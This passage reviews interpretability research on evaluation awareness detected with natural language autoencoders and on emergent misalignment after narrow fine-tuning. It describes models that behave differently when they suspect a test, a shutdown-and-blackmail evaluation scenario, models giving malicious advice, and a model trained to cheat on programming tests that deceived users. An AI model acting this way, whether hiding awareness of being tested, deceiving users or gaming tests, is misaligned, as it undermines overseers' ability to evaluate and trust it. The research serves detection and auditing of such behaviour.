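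The evidence on natural behaviour is mixed. As Donnelly and colleagues recount, Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem found in 2025 that steering models' awareness of tests changed safety-related behaviour, including compliance with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Amelie Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that inserting or deleting remarks about a test in a model's written reasoning had at most small effects on its answers. The kind of test a model suspects may matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), a study of Qwen3-32B, distinguishes suspecting a test of ability from suspecting a test of safety, and links the first to compliance. A model has reason to answer a dangerous question if it suspects a test of ability, but to refuse if it suspects a test of safety.

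### Translating activations into sentences

A probe tests only for what its designer chose to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a more open-ended method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in English.

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a short explanation z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces a vector ĥ. It contains just the layers up to the one that h came from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that its activation at this layer reflects reading a description, not the original text, so a learned linear step has to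 convert it into an estimate of h. Training both models minimises

‖h − ĥ‖²

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8) and the verbaliser writes two explanations. If the reconstructor turns the first into (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it turns the second into (1, 0), the error is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write explanations like the first. Training the verbaliser takes reinforcement learning, because words are discrete and can't change by small amounts. The reconstructor outputs a vector, so training can adjust that output directly to bring it closer to h.

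Copies of the original model write nonsense at first because they have never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which reached 0.3 or 0.4 after this training and between 0.6 and 0.8 after joint training.

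An explanation can be false even if it produces a good reconstruction. The two models could develop a private code in which odd phrases carry information a human reader would miss. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, which is good evidence against such a code. Still, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that developers validate released NLAs with the same measure they use to train them.

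### Unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

The evidence that NLAs can reveal unspoken awareness of a test comes from Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In the example Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Opus did not blackmail Kyle, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's explanation of one of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

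To measure this, the team took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a judge model look for awareness of being evaluated in the explanations. A response counted as showing awareness if the judge found it in at least one explanation. Nobody can observe what Opus believes, so the team tested the measure by checking whether it changed when the model's suspicion should change.

They first compared tests with real use. The measure flagged more than 5 percent of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned a test. It flagged only two of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. They then steered Opus towards or away from a direction for being tested. In all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose and fell as expected. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The measure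 fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Together these checks make it likely that the explanations reflect something in the activations about evaluation. It is less clear whether the activations represent being tested or only the format of an exam. On some benchmarks, the explanations that counted as aware merely named the type of exam, such as a "GPQA-style question". One of the realistic rewrites turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a chatty request for help, which removed the exam format as well as the impression of a test. The blackmail scenario is stronger evidence that the activations represent being tested, because it doesn't look like an exam.

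The percentages also depend on how many tokens the team sampled. If one explanation in 100 reveals awareness, a sample of 50 will include at least one such explanation about 39 percent of the time, and a sample of ten about 10 percent of the time. In the blackmail test, the measure flagged fewer responses than a simple search for explicit statements of awareness did, probably because those statements made up only a small part of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

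### False explanations and smaller models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations contained false claims about the text at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly the same throughout training. Most of the errors were in details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several nearby tokens. The team therefore advises reading explanations for recurring themes and checking them by other methods. However, these results cover only claims about the text, and a claim that the model suspects a test cannot be checked against the text in the same way.

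Researchers have also trained NLAs for open models. According to a comment in Hacker News' *Natural Language Autoencoders* thread, Anthropic released NLAs for Qwen 2.5 7B, two Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.3 70B. Only one of these four models is small. Several studies have tested NLAs on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs made for the original models produced the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions in the fine-tuned ones. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, and recovered the word for most of the models. Since the models never write the word, an NLA can't find it by copying the text, though it might sometimes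 guess it from the hints.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained their own NLAs on Qwen3-8B. They asked Qwen to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen guessed better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text itself for almost all of the 32 ways they asked. A small model's activations can therefore contain information that the model does not report when asked, which a search for unspoken awareness requires.

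Bazzani and Mossing used NLAs to judge whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer, and neither longer training nor a better design improved the judgements much. Judging whether a model answered differently because it suspected a test is a similar problem. Longer training also made some explanations less useful even as reconstruction improved, so a high reconstruction score doesn't reliably show that an NLA is useful.

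They did reduce the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which a judge model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. Using the judge throughout training had mostly made the explanations vague. But the judge could only check claims about the text and what might come next. It was told to ignore claims about the model's inner state, which are the claims that matter for detecting unspoken awareness.

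## Broad misalignment after narrow training

A language model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour may start to behave badly in general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large commercial model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on bad advice has the same effect. After this team, at OpenAI, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model answered a user who needed money quickly with a list that began with robbing a bank.

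Advice about cars doesn't mention bank robbery, so the model must connect the training examples with something broader. It may have learned a general concept of a bad character from the villains and swindlers in its original training text, and fine-tuning may make it act like one. Alternatively, fine-tuning may mostly change its tone and style, for example by making it more reckless or sarcastic, with harmful answers as a by-product. Either change could produce a direction in the activations that looks like a feature for misalignment.

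### How often small models go wrong

Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2025 in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. According to Wang and colleagues, models with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while 99 percent of their answers stayed coherent. Coherence matters because a damaged model that writes nonsense may seem malicious by accident.

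Turner and colleagues also produced the effect with a very small change to a model, a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter leaves the matrix W as it is and learns two vectors, a and b, so that the matrix's output for an input x becomes

Wx + (a·x)b

The added term is always a multiple of b, and its size depends on the input. Adding multiples of one vector at one layer is therefore enough to cause broad misalignment, though this doesn't show what the vector represents.

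In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in four open models. They trained each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions, repeating each question 30 times. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

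| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |

Models trained on good advice about the same subjects gave at most one misaligned answer in 240. The largest model had the highest single rate of misaligned answers, but rates differed about as much between subjects as between model sizes.

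Smaller models can also become broadly misaligned. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. On 168 questions about other subjects, the three versions gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 percent of the time. Vetter and colleagues used different questions and a different coherence threshold, so these figures don't show whether Qwen2.5-3B is more or less susceptible than the others.

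### A direction shared by differently trained models

Anna Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a direction that accompanies misaligned answers. They used a difference of means to compare two kinds of answer from the same misaligned model, rather than to compare the model with its original version.

Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many misaligned models with different training made them more aligned. This is a stronger result than finding similar directions in each model, because a direction from one model changed the behaviour of others.

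Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the models also share the parts that produce the direction. They calculated a direction for each of their fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B in much the same way, but averaged over each answer first so that long answers had no extra weight. They then patched the output of each attention head below layer 23 from a fine-tuned version into the original model, one head at a time, and measured how far the activation at layer 23 turned towards that version's direction. Three of the five most influential heads were the same in all three fine-tuned versions, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence given that there were 368 heads. But all three versions started from the same weights, and any fine-tuning on advice might affect those heads.

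They then restored the original outputs of each version's top five heads while that version wrote its answers. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to nine questions.

| Training data | No change | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
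| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The answers did not become less coherent. The five heads therefore contribute to the misalignment, especially in the finance and sports versions, but some misalignment remains without them. In another test, the outputs of the three shared heads in one version, when substituted for those in another, reproduced between 59 and 119 percent of the effect that the second version's own heads had on its preference for harmful answers.

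None of these interventions can show whether a direction represents bad character or a change in tone. Suppose one coordinate of an activation represents harm and another represents sarcasm, and the misaligned answers exceed the aligned ones by 3 in harm and 4 in sarcasm. The difference of means is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. Subtracting 5 times this unit vector from (3, 4) gives (0, 0), which removes the harm, and adding the vector increases it. But a harmless, sarcastic film review at (0, 4) scores 3.2 on this direction, higher than the 1.8 for a polite answer with dangerous advice at (3, 0).

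Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their direction may encode the content or style of the answers. They took all their answer pairs from the medical version, which makes a shared style more likely. Building the direction from polite harmful answers and sarcastic harmless ones would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Persona features

SAEs can break such a direction into parts. The OpenAI team trained one with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o as it read ordinary text. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning the model on bad advice. They then took the 1,000 features whose activation rose most and used steering to find the ten with the strongest influence on misalignment.

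The strongest of the ten features, named the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to adopt a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them less misaligned. Among the models examined, the feature's activation rose more in every misaligned version than in any aligned one.

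Arditi and Chen searched for such features in versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They measured each model's mean activation just before the reply, subtracted the original model's mean from the fine-tuned model's, and looked for the SAE features whose directions were most similar to the difference. One of the Llama features fires on prompts that tell a chatbot to be evil and ignore its rules, and a Qwen feature fires on fictional villains such as Sauron. Removing ten features from one layer of each model made misaligned answers much less common but did not eliminate them.

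Many of these features also rose, usually by less, in models that Arditi and Chen trained on good medical advice. A rise after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to show that the training data was bad. Vetter and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting one fine-tuned model from another:

Δᵢ = (mean activation of feature i after bad advice) − (mean activation after good advice on the same subject)

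Most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection to misalignment. In all four models, some of the rest concerned jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant fell.

The team chose about 30 candidate features per model based on their descriptions and added each to a model trained on good advice. A fifth of the features caused misalignment. In Gemma 2 9B, three features produced misalignment rates above 30 percent, higher than training on bad advice had produced in that model. One feature in Gemma 3 27B produced a rate of 62 percent. Llama and Qwen had the fewest effective features.

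Steering with 50 random features per model, from the same group of 200, served as a control. At the best setting for each feature, the chosen features produced misaligned answers 4.6 percent of the time on average in Gemma 2, 2.2 percent in Llama and 3.3 percent in Qwen. The random features produced them 0.2 percent of the time or less in all three models. The low averages show that most of the chosen features had little effect. But the descriptions helped predict which features would have an effect, whereas the size of a feature's increase did not.

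Researchers make a persona vector for a trait they choose in advance, such as "evil". Chen and colleagues introduced these directions in 2025, and according to *Concept Influence* (2026), persona vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will give a model the trait. Like a probe, a persona vector can detect only the trait it was made for, whereas the SAEs also revealed sarcasm in a model trained on bad medical advice.

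Developers could use both kinds of direction to detect misalignment early. When OpenAI trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with 5 percent bad data, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad data reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the same misalignment test but deceived users more often in other tests.

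### What fine-tuning changes in the neurons

If these features existed before fine-tuning, the bad examples may have taught the model very little that was new. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining.

Their test models included ones with emergent misalignment, ones with backdoors, and ones that had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour in such models, and Shone and Dunlap built auditing methods that start from the weights. Starting from the weights is useful because an auditor may not know which question would reveal the behaviour. Auditing is probably also easier because a description of what a neuron did in the base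 model is still a good guide after fine-tuning.

Shone and Dunlap found something similar with "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it. In both cases, training mostly changed when the model uses what it had already learned. For emergent misalignment, this fits the idea that the model had already learned to play a bad character. But models also learn sarcasm and recklessness in pretraining, so reuse is consistent with both readings.

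### A bad character or a change of tone

Six of the ten strongest features on OpenAI's list concern sarcasm or something close to it, such as scathing reviews and descriptions of "what not to do". This suggests that the features may represent tone. A model that has learned to give sarcastic advice might tell someone to rob a bank without representing any wish to do harm.

But a flippant tone can't explain all of the misalignment. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on two kinds of wrong advice: cartoonishly wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor, and subtly wrong advice full of technical detail. The subtle advice led to fewer satirical or absurd answers but slightly more misalignment. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, which treated satire as incoherence. Still, if a flippant tone were the cause, the subtle advice should have led to much less misalignment. Vetter and colleagues also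 trained their small models on subtly harmful answers, after a filter had removed the overtly harmful ones.

Misalignment after reinforcement learning is even harder to explain as copied style. OpenAI rewarded its reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, so the model received a score but no examples to imitate. It also became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. This suggests that the model could already adopt such a persona, and that training reinforced it because it helped earn the reward.

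Evidence from human writing is more ambiguous. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features that cause misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten by a language model as questions and answers did, even in other models.

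Vetter and colleagues conclude that the form of the answers or the phrasing of model-written text plays an important part in broad misalignment. This counts against the idea that training on any text about evil is enough to cause it. The finding is still compatible with the explanation that the model learns a bad character for the assistant, because a harmful reply in the assistant's voice is an example of how the assistant behaves, and a story about a villain is not.

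Surface details of the training data matter when developers try to reverse the misalignment. OpenAI found that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it in GPT-4o. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a faster recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, after about 40 examples of good financial advice, and the model then stayed aligned when trained on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. The model may have responded partly to length, in which case a quick recovery is weak evidence that a bad character is gone. Misalignment still occurred, so the result weakens the claim that repair is easy more than the claim that narrow training gives a model a bad character.

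If narrow training gives a model a misaligned character, that character is not consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) gave versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned AI, and asked each version which one it resembled. Versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96 percent of the time. Versions trained on insecure code or on bad security or legal advice always chose the aligned AI, although they gave many harmful answers.

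The second group's denials don't rule out a villainous character, since a villain might lie, but an explanation that fits both confession and denial predicts very little. In a preliminary analysis, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the one for describing oneself as misaligned, in every version. The steering results also suggest several characters rather than one. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature produced text about dreams of being worshipped by the whole world, and another produced rigid rules about how men and women should behave.

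The evidence therefore fits a family of harmful and mocking roles better than a single concept of a bad character or a change of tone. In models under ten billion parameters, the steering experiments show that some of these roles have features that influence behaviour. They don't show that the model recognises its own conduct as bad. An operator who asked a misaligned model about itself could get a reassuring answer.
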